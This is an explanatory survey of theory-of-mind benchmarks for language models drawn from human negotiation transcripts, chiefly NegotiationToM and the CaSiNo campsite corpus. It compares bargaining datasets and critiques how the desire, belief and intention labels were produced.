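# Theory-of-mind benchmarks built from human negotiation dialogue

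## Theory-of-mind tests and the campsite negotiations

Theory of mind is the ability to work out what others want, believe and intend. A theory-of-mind benchmark is a standard set of questions that measures this ability in a language model. Some benchmarks draw their questions from negotiations between people. *NegotiationToM* (Chan, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) is the main example, and uses transcripts of pairs of people dividing up camping supplies. Its questions cover what each speaker wants, what each speaker thinks the other wants, and what a speaker is trying to achieve with a particular remark.

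Scoring a theory-of-mind test requires an answer key, but nobody can directly observe a negotiator's mental state. Researchers have used substitutes: the judgements of people who read the transcript, preferences that an experimenter assigned to the participants and used to set their pay, and the participants' own reports of what they thought. How well each of these reflects a negotiator's mental state depends partly on how the conversations were produced.

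### Theory of mind and the false-belief test

The term "theory of mind" comes from the psychologists Premack and Woodruff (1978), who asked whether chimpanzees have one. On their definition, an individual has a theory of mind if he "imputes mental states to himself ...". They called it a theory because nobody can observe mental states directly and because someone who infers them can use them to predict what others will do. According to OECS, an online encyclopedia of cognitive science, primatologists at first answered no and set the question aside, but it prompted developmental psychologists to ask when children acquire the ability.

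Chan and colleagues classified mental states using the belief-desire-intention model, which goes back to the philosopher Michael Bratman's 1987 work. *Towards A Holistic Landscape of Situated Theory of Mind* (Ma, Sansom and colleagues, 2023) defines the three terms. A belief is information that a person judges to be true. A desire is a motivation that may affect what a person does without committing them to anything. An intention is a choice with commitment, usually tied to concrete action towards a goal. Suppose a camper wants all the spare food and all the spare firewood. Both are desires, even if the camper knows that the neighbour will never give up both. The camper may also believe, rightly or wrongly, that the neighbour cares mostly about water. Once the camper settles on a plan and offers all the water for all the firewood, the camper has an intention too.

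The classic test of theory of mind uses a false belief, because a child can answer correctly about a true one by reporting where an object is, without considering what anyone believes. Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner published the first test of this kind in 1983. Their abstract, reprinted in PsychTable's *Theory of Mind*, describes children aged three to nine watching a character put an object in one place before it was moved to another in the character's absence. In the best-known version, Sally hides a marble in a basket, Anne moves it to a box while Sally is out, and the child has to say where Sally will look. Children under four typically point to the box. Another version uses a familiar container with unexpected contents, such as a crayon box full of sweets, and asks what a newcomer will think it holds.

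### Why test makers looked beyond stories

These tests are short stories, so they are easy to give to a language model. In 2023 Michal Kosinski reported that OpenAI's GPT-3.5 solved them about as well as nine-year-old children do. Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, changed small details in Kosinski's stories.

In one story, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate", cannot see inside and reads the label. Asked to complete a sentence about what Sam believes is in the bag, GPT-3.5 put 99% of its probability on chocolate, which is correct. Ullman then wrote three variants in which Sam has no reason to believe the label, but the model still put 95% on chocolate when the bag was transparent, 98% when Sam could not read, and 97% when a friend she trusts had already told her about the popcorn. The model did better with the transparent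 bag when the sentence was about what Sam "loves eating", which it completed with popcorn more often than with chocolate, by 58% to 36%.

Ullman argued that such failures should count for more than the average score. If a machine gets a hundred easy multiplications right and then fails completely on 213 × 261, the sensible conclusion is that it memorised answers, not that it has learned 99% of multiplication. GPT-3.5 had probably picked up a shortcut, a surface cue that gives the right answer without the reasoning the test is meant to require. In most stories of this type, the character believes the label, so a model can pass by repeating it.

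GPT-3.5 is long out of date, and Ullman thought it reasonable to suppose that some later model would pass the altered stories, so these scores are mainly of historical interest. The objection to the method is still relevant. Ma and colleagues point out that the training text of language models may well include the psychology papers that describe the tests, a problem known as data contamination. They also found that many existing benchmarks consisted of written stories, often filled in from templates that repeat the same cues hundreds of times. Ullman added that once somebody publishes a systematic generator of test stories, developers can train a model on its output, and a pass is then weak evidence of what the model has learned.

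Chan and colleagues therefore wanted conversations between people in a recognisable real-life setting, containing more than numbers and counter-offers, and with a low risk that models had already seen them. Bargaining suits this purpose because each side has private wants and usually some reason to hide part of them. Each side also gains by guessing the other's wants correctly, since the easiest concession is something that you value little and your partner values a lot. The evidence arrives gradually, so a careful reader should revise their guesses as the talk goes on. In one of their examples, a speaker first asks for food and says that water hardly matters, then a round later settles for three packages of firewood and one of food, so the reader has to reconsider what that speaker wants most.

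Using human conversation does not resolve every objection to the stories. Ma and colleagues complained that most benchmarks make the model a passive observer, and a model that reads a finished negotiation is still an observer. Contamination also remains possible because the campsite conversations have been public since 2021. Chan and colleagues ran a check in 2024 and judged contamination unlikely, but that check does not cover models trained since then.

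### The campsite task, as a participant met it

The conversations come from *CaSiNo* (short for Camp Site Negotiations), a corpus that Chawla, Ramirez and colleagues (2021) collected over a month on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small online jobs for pay. Workers had to be in the United States and have at least 500 approved jobs and an approval rate of 95% or more. For about 20 minutes of work, the listing promised $0.30 for taking part, another $1.70 for finishing and a bonus that depended on the result.

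Participants first completed a survey about age, gender, ethnicity and education, followed by two personality measures. One measured whether they tend to cooperate or look after themselves, and the other was a ten-item version of the standard five-trait test. They then watched a training video in which two art collectors negotiate. It recommended opening with high offers, discussing preferences, showing emotion where appropriate and arguing from one's own needs. Chawla and colleagues included the video because research suggests that most people negotiate badly, and a system that learned from bad negotiators would negotiate badly too.

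Next the participant read a scenario in which two neighbours at a campsite already have basic supplies and must divide some extras: three packages of food, three bottles of water and three bundles of firewood. They have basic supplies because otherwise common sense would put water above firewood for everybody, and a participant told to want firewood most would have trouble playing the part. The software then randomly ranked the three items as High, Medium and Low priority for the participant. This ranking is the assigned preference, and the partner did not see it. Before meeting the partner, the participant had to write a reason for each item's rank. Some participants wrote about teenage sons with large appetites, and others about medicine that has to be taken with plenty of water or arthritis that gets worse in the cold.

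The two then typed messages in turn, at least ten in all, and could add emoticons for joy, sadness, anger or surprise. *Towards Emotion-Aware Agents For Negotiation Dialogues* (Chawla, Clever and colleagues, 2021) reports that about 15% of messages contain an emoticon, and nearly 80% of those include the joy emoticon. When the pair had a deal, one of them entered the exact division, and the other could accept it, reject it or walk away. Afterwards both rated how satisfied they were with the outcome and how much they liked their opponent, on five-point scales.

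Each package of a High item was worth 5 points, a Medium item 4 and a Low item 3, so a person who got all nine packages would have earned 36 points. Each point paid 8.33 cents, for a bonus of up to $3 on top of the base pay of $2. If either person walked away, both received the equivalent of 5 points, or about 42 cents.

The finished corpus has 1,030 two-person dialogues from 846 people, with an average of 11.6 utterances per dialogue (about six from each speaker) and 22 tokens, or slightly fewer words, per utterance. The average person appears in more than two dialogues, so many speakers had already practised. Chawla and colleagues dropped conversations that broke off, had very short messages, or included swearing or talk about the job instead of the camping trip. They also dropped people who could not correctly answer questions about their own priorities. This is useful for a test maker,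 because questions about what a speaker wants work poorly if the speaker has forgotten it.

### One deal in points

Chawla and colleagues print one negotiation in full. The first camper ranked water highest, then food, then firewood. The second ranked food highest, then firewood, then water. The second camper opened by asking for some firewood and mentioned liking big fires, although food was worth more to them. The first replied that fires mattered little to their group and that they would rather have water. The second offered all the water in return for all the food. The first refused, since food was essential to the group's morale, and asked for one package of it. The second then reminded the first of their remark that fires mattered little, and proposed to take all the firewood and leave the first camper the water and one package of food. They agreed to this split.

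| | Food | Water | Firewood | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First camper: points per package | 4 | 5 | 3 | |
| First camper: packages taken | 1 | 3 | 0 | 4 |
| First camper: points scored | 4 | 15 | 0 | 19 |
| Second camper: points per package | 5 | 3 | 4 | |
| Second camper: packages taken | 2 | 0 | 3 | 5 |
| Second camper: points scored | 10 | 0 | 12 | 22 |

The first camper earned a bonus of $1.58 and the second earned $1.83. Together they scored 41 points. The best possible total for their two preference orders is 42, which they would have reached by giving the second camper the last package of food as well. But the scores would then have been 15 and 27, and the first camper had no reason to accept that.

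How much a pair can gain by understanding each other depends on how their preference orders compare. If both have the same order, each package is worth the same to both, and the total is 36 points however they split the supplies. If the orders differ only by a swap of two neighbouring items, as when both rank food first but disagree about water and firewood, the best total is 39. For any other pair of orders it is 42. If the two orders were random and independent, the best total would be 36 for a sixth of pairs, 39 for a third and 42 for half.

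Chawla and colleagues found that pairs with more to gain scored more together, with a correlation of 0.425. This is some evidence that partners communicated what they wanted. Two people who tossed a coin for each package would average 36 points together however they ranked the items, so the higher totals mean that packages tended to go to whoever valued them more. The correlation is weaker evidence that anyone reasoned about their partner's mind, because pairs would make some of the same gain if each person just pushed for their own favourite item and the favourites differed.

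### Other records of bargaining

Chan and colleagues could have started from several other collections of negotiation dialogue. A test maker needs a record of what the speakers privately wanted and dialogue that gives a reader something to reason from, but few collections have both.

In *Deal or No Deal?* (2017), Lewis, Yarats and colleagues had pairs of Mechanical Turk workers divide a handful of books, hats and balls. Each worker saw private values for the items, set so that the whole pile was worth 10 points to them. The dataset therefore records exactly how much each item was worth to each side, which is more detailed than a ranking. The 5,808 dialogues are short, averaging 6.6 turns of 7.6 words, and Chawla and colleagues observe that most of them amount to an exchange of offers because the items have no context.

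*Decoupling Strategy and Generation in Negotiation Dialogues* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2018) took the opposite approach with CraigslistBargain. Pairs of workers haggled as buyer and seller over 1,402 real Craigslist advertisements, most with photographs. They embellished the goods, offered free delivery and brought up sick mothers. Both could see the listed price, but only the buyer had a private target, set at 50, 70 or 90% of that price, and this target is the only private preference recorded. The side offers make the talk lively but the deals hard to score. A television for $225 is worth more to the buyer with delivery than without, but the data do not record how much more.

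People playing games for their own sake come closer to natural talk. *Discourse Structure and Dialogue Acts in Multiparty Dialogue*, by Asher, Hunter and colleagues, describes the STAC corpus, 1,081 stretches of chat from an online version of the board game The Settlers of Catan, in which players trade wood, ore and other resources. The messages are misspelt and full of jokes, several conversations often run at once, and the average turn has only 4.2 tokens by He and colleagues' count. The game log records what each player secretly held, so it can expose an apparent lie about resources. In one exchange, a player asks whether anyone has ore, and another, who has two, says no. The log does not record what each player wanted, which would change with every roll of the dice, so a test maker would have to infer it. *A Multi-Party Dialogue Ressource in French* (2022) presents DinG, a spoken counterpart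 consisting of transcripts of spontaneous conversation during games of Catan.

*Language of Bargaining* (Heddaya, Dworkin and colleagues, 2023) is also attractive because its negotiations are spoken. It contains 178 house sales recorded over audio calls, averaging 42.5 turns, between participants recruited through university behavioural laboratories. In a comparison condition, people could exchange only numbers. The average price was the same, but pairs who could talk needed about six new offers rather than eighteen, and they reached agreement 97% of the time rather than 90%. The collection is flawed as a theory-of-mind test because every buyer privately valued the house at $235,000 and every seller at $225,000, so a model that learned those two figures once could give the right answer for every transcript.

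The corpus closest to CaSiNo in design is the newer *KODIS* (Hale, Rakshit and colleagues, 2025), in which 4,061 people from over 75 countries acted out a dispute between a customer and a seller about a basketball jersey. Instead of being assigned preferences, each participant divided 100 points among four issues, such as a refund or an apology, and was paid a bonus accordingly. After the conversation, participants were also asked to rank their partner's priorities, so the corpus contains a direct report of belief, which CaSiNo lacks. Some participants unknowingly argued with GPT-4 because no human partner turned up in time, and a test maker would want to leave those dialogues out.

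| Corpus | Collected by | Size | Talk | Private wants on record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaSiNo | Chawla and colleagues | 1,030 dialogues | 11.6 utterances of 22 tokens | Ranking of three items, both sides |
| DealOrNoDeal | Lewis and colleagues | 5,808 dialogues | 6.6 turns of 7.6 words | Point values, both sides |
| CraigslistBargain | He and colleagues | 6,682 dialogues | 9.2 turns of 15.5 tokens | Target price, buyer only |
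| STAC | Asher and colleagues | 1,081 dialogues | 8.5 turns of 4.2 tokens | None, but players' hidden resources |
| House sales | Heddaya and colleagues | 178 dialogues | 42.5 spoken turns | Valuations, identical for every pair |
| KODIS | Hale and colleagues | 4,061 participants | At least eight messages before a final offer | 100 points over four issues, chosen by each side |

CaSiNo was a reasonable choice in 2024 because it had longer messages than the other typed collections then available and recorded how both speakers ranked the items. A ranking is less detailed than point values, but it has a practical advantage. A reader can often tell from ordinary conversation that someone prefers water to firewood, but can hardly ever tell by how much.

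### In what sense the negotiations are real

Chan and colleagues describe their benchmark as testing theory of mind in real-world negotiation. That description is partly accurate, because the participants chose their own words, each talked to another person who had a competing interest, and the outcome changed what they earned.

The participants' preferences, however, were assigned. A participant who put firewood first was following the software's instructions and then had to find a reason. Many drew on their own camping trips, so a message may combine a true story with an assigned preference. This is a real drawback, but it lets the experimenter know the assigned order for certain, which nobody can for a player of Catan. The assigned order also stayed fixed. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that people's preferences in life may change during a negotiation, and a test built on their corpus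 cannot cover someone who is undecided or whose preferences change.

Participants in CaSiNo had little money at stake. Getting one package of a High item instead of a Low one was worth 17 cents, and the basic $2 did not depend on the deal. Heddaya and colleagues put at least $40 an hour at stake in each round. CaSiNo participants may have settled for a friendly and roughly fair division sooner than people would with their own supplies at risk. Chawla and colleagues quote workers who enjoyed the task and felt comfortable doing it, but they describe the quotations as cherry-picked, so the quotations don't show how seriously the average worker took it.

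The training video probably affects a theory-of-mind test more than the money does. It trained people to discuss their preferences and argue from personal needs, and these are the clues readers use to infer what a speaker wants. Untrained negotiators may talk about themselves less, or less clearly. If so, a model's score on these dialogues will overstate how well it would understand an ordinary negotiation. Nobody collected a matching set of campsite negotiations without the video, so the size of the effect is unknown.

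The conversations are also unusually peaceful. Someone walked away in 36 of them, or 3.5%, while Hale and colleagues report about 18% for KODIS. They attribute the difference to the anger and entrenched positions that arise in disputes but not in deals between strangers with no history. That is plausible, but walking away also paid more in the KODIS jersey dispute, at 70 cents against 42 in the campsite negotiations, and Chawla and colleagues had removed campsite dialogues with bad language. Either way, a model that does well on the campsite dialogues has barely been tested on people who are furious with each other. The range of speakers is also narrow. All of them worked on Mechanical Turk in the United States and wrote in English, and 74% were white Americans.

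KODIS includes a wider range of speakers and lets them choose their own priorities, but it still has the other limits. Hale and colleagues warn that their data come from one artificial scenario, and that pay and anonymity may have affected how people behaved. In real disputes, the parties often know each other and have to live with the result.

The campsite transcripts can still be useful for testing theory of mind even though the participants were role-playing. A reader can infer what a person wants from what they say, whether the preference is real or randomly assigned. The difficulty is that participants sometimes wanted things that the ranking leaves out. Points and satisfaction were only moderately correlated (0.376), and Chawla and colleagues noticed that some people who scored poorly were still satisfied because they thought their partner had good reasons for needing the supplies.

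## Labels written by outside readers of the transcript

CaSiNo includes the ranking that the software assigned to each participant, but Chan and colleagues did not use it as the answer key for NegotiationToM. They call the assigned ranking a "global" desire. Their questions are about the "local" desire, which is the ranking that a reader can infer from the conversation so far, so they needed annotators who had not taken part in the conversations to label the transcripts.

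This is fair to the models, because nobody could know that water is a speaker's top priority until the speaker gives some sign of it. But each participant had a complete ranking before typing the first message, so an annotator who marks a speaker's desire as "Not Given" is describing the evidence in the transcript rather than the speaker's mind.

### From transcripts to questions

Chan and colleagues started from the part of CaSiNo in which Chawla and colleagues had already labelled the negotiating strategies in each utterance. They divided every dialogue into rounds of one utterance per speaker, then made a text for each round containing the dialogue up to that point. A six-round negotiation therefore becomes six texts, the first containing only round 1 and the last containing the whole conversation. The annotators labelled each text using only what the speakers had said by then, so the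 correct answers can change as the speakers reveal more.

The annotators were five graduate students at English-speaking universities. The researchers checked the students' work on the first 100 rounds and explained their typical errors in detail. This probably made the labels more consistent, but it also means the labels partly reflect the researchers' conventions for reading a negotiation.

For each truncated dialogue, the annotators answered three questions about each speaker's desire (which item has high, medium and low priority) and three about each speaker's belief (which item the speaker thinks has high, medium and low priority for the partner). The possible answers were water, food, firewood and Not Given. One more question, about what a speaker intended by a particular utterance, brings the total to seven per utterance.

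The benchmark has 395 dialogues, 2,380 rounds and 4,618 utterances. That is 142 fewer than two utterances per round (4,760), because some dialogues end on the first speaker's message. Seven questions per utterance would make 32,326, but Chan and colleagues report about 13,800. Their figure matches three questions per utterance (13,854), so they evidently counted the three places in a ranking as a single question.

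A later benchmark with the same lead author supports this reading. For *XToM*, Chan, Yim and colleagues (2025) translated 300 NegotiationToM items from English into Chinese, German, French and Japanese, and they report 586 questions each on desire, belief and intention in each language. They call the items dialogues, but 586 utterances across 300 items is about two per item, so the items must be truncated dialogues with questions only about the latest round.

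Chawla and colleagues report 396 dialogues with strategy labels and 4,615 utterances, so NegotiationToM has one fewer dialogue and three more utterances. Neither group explains the difference, which is too small to affect any result.

Annotators can often fill in only part of a ranking. In one example from Chan and colleagues, the first speaker asks what the other is most interested in, and the second asks for some more firewood to keep a dog warm. The second speaker's desire is then labeled firewood for High and Not Given for both Medium and Low. When two places are known, the third follows by elimination, so Chan and colleagues count it as a reasoning error when a model names water as a speaker's highest priority and food as the lowest but answers that the middle one is unknown.

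They do not seem to have applied this rule everywhere. For one version of the test, they printed a list of 22 rankings from which a model could choose. The list correctly omits the ranking with water as High, food as Low and Medium left open. But it includes six rankings in which Medium and Low are known and only High is open, even though elimination would fill those too.

### Three rounds of one negotiation

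Chan and colleagues print one labelled dialogue, which shows how the annotators derived rankings from what the speakers said. In the first round, one speaker says they are looking forward to the trip and asks whether the other group wants anything in particular from the extra supplies. The second speaker replies by asking which item the first needs most. Neither has named an item, so the annotators marked every place in every ranking as Not Given. They labelled the intentions of the first message as Build-Rapport and Discover-Preference, and the intention of the reply as Discover-Preference.

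In the second round, the first speaker says "we actually really need all three items", adds that they want a deal that is fair to the other side, and asks again what the other family needs. The second speaker insists that the first must need one item most, and suggests building a deal around it. The rankings are still all Not Given. The first speaker has expressed a desire in the ordinary sense, but the desire question covers only the order of the items, which the first speaker hasn't given.

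In the third round, the annotators give complete rankings for both speakers. The first speaker says that the forest is close by, so their people would be more interested in having enough food than firewood. The annotators rank food first, water second and firewood last for this speaker. The sentence alone establishes only that food ranks above firewood, which fits three of the six possible orders. But the second speaker had just asked which item the first needs most, so food is the answer to that question. A group that can collect wood in the forest also has little use for more of it. That leaves water in the middle, even though the first speaker has not mentioned it by name.

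The second speaker then says that they really need food too, adds "I don't care much for water either", and proposes to take all three bundles of firewood, two packages of food and one bottle of water. The annotators ranked food first, firewood second and water last. They followed the speaker's statements, which express a strong need for food and little interest in water, and put firewood in the remaining place. The offer suggests that firewood comes first, because the speaker asks for all of it but leaves one package of food. The speaker may have been conceding food to a partner who also wants it, or may have preferred firewood all along. The annotators switched food and firewood one round later.

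| Labels after | First speaker's desire | Second speaker's belief about the first | Second speaker's desire | First speaker's belief about the second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | Not Given | Not Given | Not Given | Not Given |
| Round 2 | Not Given | Not Given | Not Given | Not Given |
| Round 3 | Food, water, firewood | Food, water, firewood | Food, firewood, water | Food, firewood, water |

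The answer key has twelve rankings for these three rounds. Eight are entirely Not Given, and the other four are two different rankings that each appear twice. The benchmark therefore tests far fewer separate inferences than it has questions (13,854). A model that misreads one sentence can lose marks on both the speaker's desire and the partner's belief about it, in that round and every later one until somebody says something new.

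### Rankings inferred from offers

Statements such as "I need food most" are easy to convert into a ranking. Offers are harder, because people make them partly in response to what the other side has just proposed. Chan and colleagues wrote worked examples to show models how to answer, and these treat offers as direct evidence of preference.

In one of these dialogues, both speakers say that they need firewood most. The first proposes to take two firewood, two food and one water. The model answer for the first speaker is firewood, food, water, which is reasonable, since the speaker had a free choice and asked for more food than water. The second speaker calls this proposal unfair and, when asked what would be fair, requests two firewood, one food and two water. The model answer for the second speaker is firewood, water, food.

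That answer is much less certain. The first speaker's proposal would already have left the second with one firewood, one food and two water, and the counter-offer changes only the firewood. The second speaker may prefer water to food, or may have accepted the proposed split of both and asked only for one more bundle of firewood. Someone who ranked food above water could easily have made the same counter-offer. Not Given would have been a defensible answer for Medium and Low, but the benchmark would have marked it wrong.

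An opening offer is better evidence of what the speaker wants than the reply is of what the other person wants, so the order in which people speak can affect the ranking a reader assigns them. An annotator could allow for this but can't record confidence in the labels, so the answer key doesn't distinguish a ranking the speaker stated outright from one the annotator guessed from a counter-offer.

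### Belief labels that repeat the partner's desire

In the table above, each speaker's belief matches the partner's desire in every round. For example, when the second speaker's expressed ranking is food, firewood, water, the first speaker believes that is the second speaker's ranking. The table contains no false beliefs, and the annotation method makes them unlikely. The desire label is what a reader can infer about a speaker from the conversation so far. Chan and colleagues define the belief label as what the partner assumes about that speaker from the information received in the conversation. The annotator and the partner have seen the same messages, so annotators will usually give the same answer for desire and belief.

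This brings back the problem that false-belief tests were designed to avoid, because a model can ignore the words "Agent 1 thinks" and report what Agent 2 wants. If the two labels always match, the model's answers can't show whether it tracks beliefs or only preferences.

Chan and colleagues don't report how often the desire and belief labels coincide across the 395 dialogues. They have published the data in a locked archive, with the password on the project page, so a direct count would be easy. The graduate students who later took the test scored exactly the same on desire as on belief, both for single answers and for whole conversations, which suggests that the two sets of labels are very similar. However, agreement among the annotators differs by up to about two percentage points between the desire and belief questions. It would have been identical if every annotator had copied every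 answer across, so at least some of them sometimes gave different answers. Those differences may reflect misunderstandings between the speakers or mistakes by the annotators.

Misunderstandings do occur in the dialogues. In another worked example, a speaker asked about supplies replies, "I think I'm good. I'm not 100% sure." She explains that her husband has bought straws that filter lake water, but that she does not really trust them. According to the model answer, she intends to build rapport and to point out that she does not need an item. But her partner replies that it sounds as if she needs water too. If the model answer is right about her, this reply shows that the partner has just formed a false belief. A careful annotator could record a low priority for water under her desire and a higher one under her partner's belief. Chan and colleagues do not print the rankings for this dialogue,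 so it is unclear whether the annotators did so.

Other false beliefs would leave no trace in the transcript. Chawla and colleagues mention the well-known fixed-pie bias, in which negotiators assume that the other side wants the same things they do. A participant who ranks water first may therefore start out believing that the partner does too. The belief label for the first round would still be Not Given, because the speakers have not yet discussed their priorities. As with desire, Not Given means that the transcript lacks evidence, and the participant may still hold a belief.

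A test can have separate answers for beliefs and preferences. *Mind or Message?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes one in which language models negotiated against each other. In each of 160 pairings, two models with private tables of points bargained over five issues, such as the terms of a job offer. The researchers then asked each model which issue mattered most to its partner and, separately, which issue the partner thought mattered most to the model. They could compare the second answer with what the partner had reported.

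The partner's belief was correct 51.2% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. An answer key that marked every belief as true would have been wrong about nearly half of them. The models predicted the partner's belief, right or wrong, 72.5% of the time.

This result partly supports NegotiationToM. Its belief labels follow what the speakers have expressed, which may differ from what they privately want. Li and colleagues concluded that their models tracked the conversation much better than the partner's hidden priorities. If people are similar, an outside reader using the conversation will often identify a participant's belief even when that belief is false. But the models got more than a quarter of their predictions wrong, and they may have predicted each other more easily than people would, since they process text in similar ways.

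Li and colleagues also found something like the fixed-pie bias. They gave models a finished transcript and changed only the models' own table of points. The models identified a negotiator's top priority 66.6% of the time when their own points matched that negotiator's, and 51.6% of the time when the points were opposed. The models were using their own points to fill gaps in the evidence. If a human participant does the same, a reader with no stake in the supplies cannot recover the resulting beliefs from the text.

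A defender of the belief question can reply that it still requires taking a perspective. To say what the first speaker thinks the second wants, a model has to work out whose ranking the question is about and avoid giving the first speaker's own. In the third round of the example the two rankings differ, so a model that mixes up the speakers gets the question wrong. The question also fits most real conversation, where people generally understand each other and a listener has to keep track of who knows what. Nearly every model that Chan and colleagues tested scored lower on belief than on desire, so the extra step seems to add some difficulty even if the answers are mostly the same.

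This defence has some merit, but it supports only a modest description of what the question measures. Reasoning about beliefs requires distinguishing the two speakers, and models can fail at that, but a reader can do it without considering that anyone might be mistaken. The lower scores may also be due to awkward wording, since models had to answer "what is the high preference for items Agent 1 thinks Agent 2 is?" A clearer test would use the same wording on dialogues where one speaker has visibly misunderstood the other, as with the water filters, and report the scores on those dialogues separately.

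### When the first speaker could have held the belief

A second problem affects only the belief labels for the person who speaks first in each round. Annotators assigned the labels after reading the whole round, including the second speaker's reply, which may contain the information that the first speaker's belief depends on.

In the third round of the printed dialogue, for example, Chan and colleagues label the first speaker's message about food and the forest with the belief that the second speaker ranks food first, firewood second and water last. But the second speaker said nothing about their priorities until replying to that message, so the belief label that fitted the evidence when the first speaker was typing was still Not Given.

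The timing is correct for the second speaker, who had read the first speaker's message before answering. The first speaker's label is also correct for the end of the round, which is what the question is literally about. The problem comes from combining that belief with the utterance printed next to it. Chan and colleagues describe intentions as based on desires and beliefs, but in the third round the first speaker's belief cannot have influenced the message beside it.

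Some of the prompts contain the same hindsight. In one, Chan and colleagues ask a model to infer the first speaker's strategy in asking "What are you most interested in?" The prompt includes the second speaker's reply about firewood, and one version also states that firewood is the second speaker's top priority. The first speaker asked because they did not know this. A model can still recognise a question about preferences, but the prompt includes no warning that the first speaker lacked this information.

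The first speaker's belief labels number 2,380 out of 4,618. Most are probably unaffected, since the label can change only in rounds where the second speaker reveals something new. Those rounds, however, are the most informative for a test of belief. To analyze why the first speaker wrote a message, researchers can use that speaker's belief label from the end of the previous round.

### Intentions converted from strategy labels

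Chan and colleagues instead derived the intention labels from CaSiNo's existing strategy labels, converting each one into an intention because they considered a negotiating strategy closely associated with a particular intention. Three researchers on the CaSiNo project had assigned the strategy labels. They refined their guidelines on five dialogues, measured their agreement on ten others, and labelled each utterance as a whole. An utterance can have several labels, and it is labelled Non-strategic if no strategy is evident.

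| CaSiNo label | What it covers | Times used | NegotiationToM intention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small-Talk | Chat about things other than the negotiation | 1,054 | Build-Rapport |
| Empathy | A kind response to the partner's personal situation | 254 | Show-Empathy |
| Coordination | Offering a trade or mutual concession, or suggesting that the two work together | 579 | Promote-Coordination |
| No-Need | Saying that the speaker can do without an item | 196 | No-Need |
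| Elicit-Pref | Trying to find out the partner's priorities | 377 | Discover-Preference |
| Undervalue-Partner | Playing down what the partner needs | 131 | Undermine-Requirements |
| Vouch-Fairness | Appealing to fairness for one's own benefit | 439 | Callout-Fairness |
| Self-Need | Arguing from the speaker's own need for an item | 964 | Describe-Need |
| Other-Need | Arguing from somebody else's need, such as a child's | 409 | Describe-Need |
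| Non-strategic | No evident strategy | 1,455 | No-Intention |

This saved much work, but it also meant that the answers to the intention questions were public before the benchmark existed, because Chawla and colleagues had released their strategy labels with the corpus in 2021. The locked archive keeps the desire and belief labels away from programs that collect web pages for training data, but anyone can reconstruct the intention labels from the older release and the table above. For XToM, Chan and colleagues tried to make GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 reproduce NegotiationToM items in five languages. Neither model did so in any trial, although GPT-4o reproduced material from ToMi, an older set of template stories, in up to 36 of 100 trials. The check makes it unlikely that those two models had memorised the text, but models that learned from the strategy labels without memorising them could still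 pass it.

A strategy label describes what an utterance does, whereas an intention is the reason for saying it. The two are close for some labels, since someone who asks which item you need most almost certainly wants to find out. For other labels, the conversion to an intention only restates the act. No-Need becomes "to point out they do not need an item", but a negotiator usually says this for a further reason, such as getting a different item in return. Small talk may be an attempt to build rapport or ordinary politeness. An outside reader can identify the act from the transcript with some confidence but often has to guess the reason. The nine options rarely require a model to infer more than the act.

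The conversion can also change the meaning of a label. In the second round of the printed dialogue, the first speaker says they want a deal that is fair to the other side. The label is Callout-Fairness, which comes from Vouch-Fairness. Chawla and colleagues define Vouch-Fairness as a call for fairness for personal benefit and class it as self-interested. The remark sounds more like an offer to cooperate. In the same round, the second speaker suggests building a deal around whatever the first needs most. This fits the definition of Coordination, which includes implicit suggestions to work together, but the only label is Discover-Preference.

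Chan and colleagues merged Self-Need and Other-Need because both describe a need for an item. The merger makes sense for a question about what an utterance communicates, but it discards a distinction that Chawla and colleagues had found useful. They treated arguing on behalf of other people, but not Self-Need, as a competitive tactic, and found that greater use of it went with lower satisfaction and fewer points. A negotiator who says that the children will go hungry may be applying more pressure than one who says "I get hungry on hikes", but both utterances now get the same intention label. Chan and colleagues also included Coordination and Empathy in the benchmark, although Chawla and colleagues had left both out of their own analysis because the labels were too subjective.

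The most serious weakness is in how offers are labelled. In the negotiation that Chawla and colleagues print in full, the second camper asks, "You can have all the water if we can have all the food?" This is labelled Non-strategic, so under the conversion the speaker has no intention. But the speaker is plainly offering a trade, which the definition of Coordination explicitly includes. The same camper's next proposal, which led to the deal, is labelled both Coordination and Undervalue-Partner. A model that answers Promote-Coordination for both offers applies the definition correctly but is marked wrong on the first.

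Models see this label as the slightly milder option "No clear intention in the utterance". The milder wording does not help much here, because few utterances in a negotiation have a clearer purpose than a specific offer. In the fourth round of the printed NegotiationToM dialogue, the second speaker proposes a division and adds that the partner will not need firewood so close to the forest. That message is also labeled No-Intention, although Undermine-Requirements is supposed to cover playing down a partner's need.

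The list of labels makes such cases likely, though these could be isolated slips. It has no label for making an offer, checking its terms or accepting it. Coordination covers offers that involve a trade or a mutual concession, and the annotators had to decide case by case whether a proposal was cooperative enough to count. They labelled much of the rest Non-strategic. In the full CaSiNo example, five of the eleven messages have this label even though their purpose is obvious: the water-for-food offer, a question about what the partner has in mind, a message restating the proposed division, and two acceptances.

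This did little harm for Chawla and colleagues, who wanted to study persuasion. A plain "that seems like an alright trade" contains none, so Non-strategic is a reasonable description of it. The same label is a problem when it serves as a claim about the speaker's mind. Non-strategic is the most common label in the corpus and applies to 1,455 of 4,615 utterances, or about 32%. Nobody has reported how many of these are offers or acceptances. Relabelling them with separate categories for making, checking and accepting an offer would show how often NegotiationToM penalises a model for recognising an intention the speaker had.

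## Assigned preferences, and what negotiators conceal or misstate

The software assigned each CaSiNo participant a ranking of the items, which serves as an answer key that needs no annotators. The ranking exists for both speakers in every dialogue, whereas the graduate students labelled fewer than half of the dialogues. It is also exact, because it determined which item earned the speaker 5 points per package, while annotators can disagree about what a speaker seems to want.

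The drawback of assigned preferences is that they can differ from anything a reader could infer at the time. In the negotiation that Chawla and colleagues print in full, for example, food was worth most to the second camper, but the camper began by asking for firewood. A careful reader would then rank firewood first, which matches the expressed preference but contradicts the assigned one.

This is why Chan and colleagues asked about the expressed preference. But researchers can't use an answer key made from readers' inferences to check whether those readers were right about the speaker. They can check this against the assigned ranking, at least for the three items it covers.

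### Recovering the ranking from part of a conversation

Researchers who build bargaining software call the task of working out the other side's priorities "opponent modelling". Chawla, Lucas and colleagues (2022), in *Opponent Modeling in Negotiation Dialogues by Related Data Adaptation*, trained a model to do this on CaSiNo. They used each dialogue twice, once from each participant's side, giving 2,060 examples. The model predicted the partner's assigned ranking after each of the partner's first five messages. Because speakers alternate, its input by the fifth prediction included nine or ten messages in total, which is most of an average dialogue.

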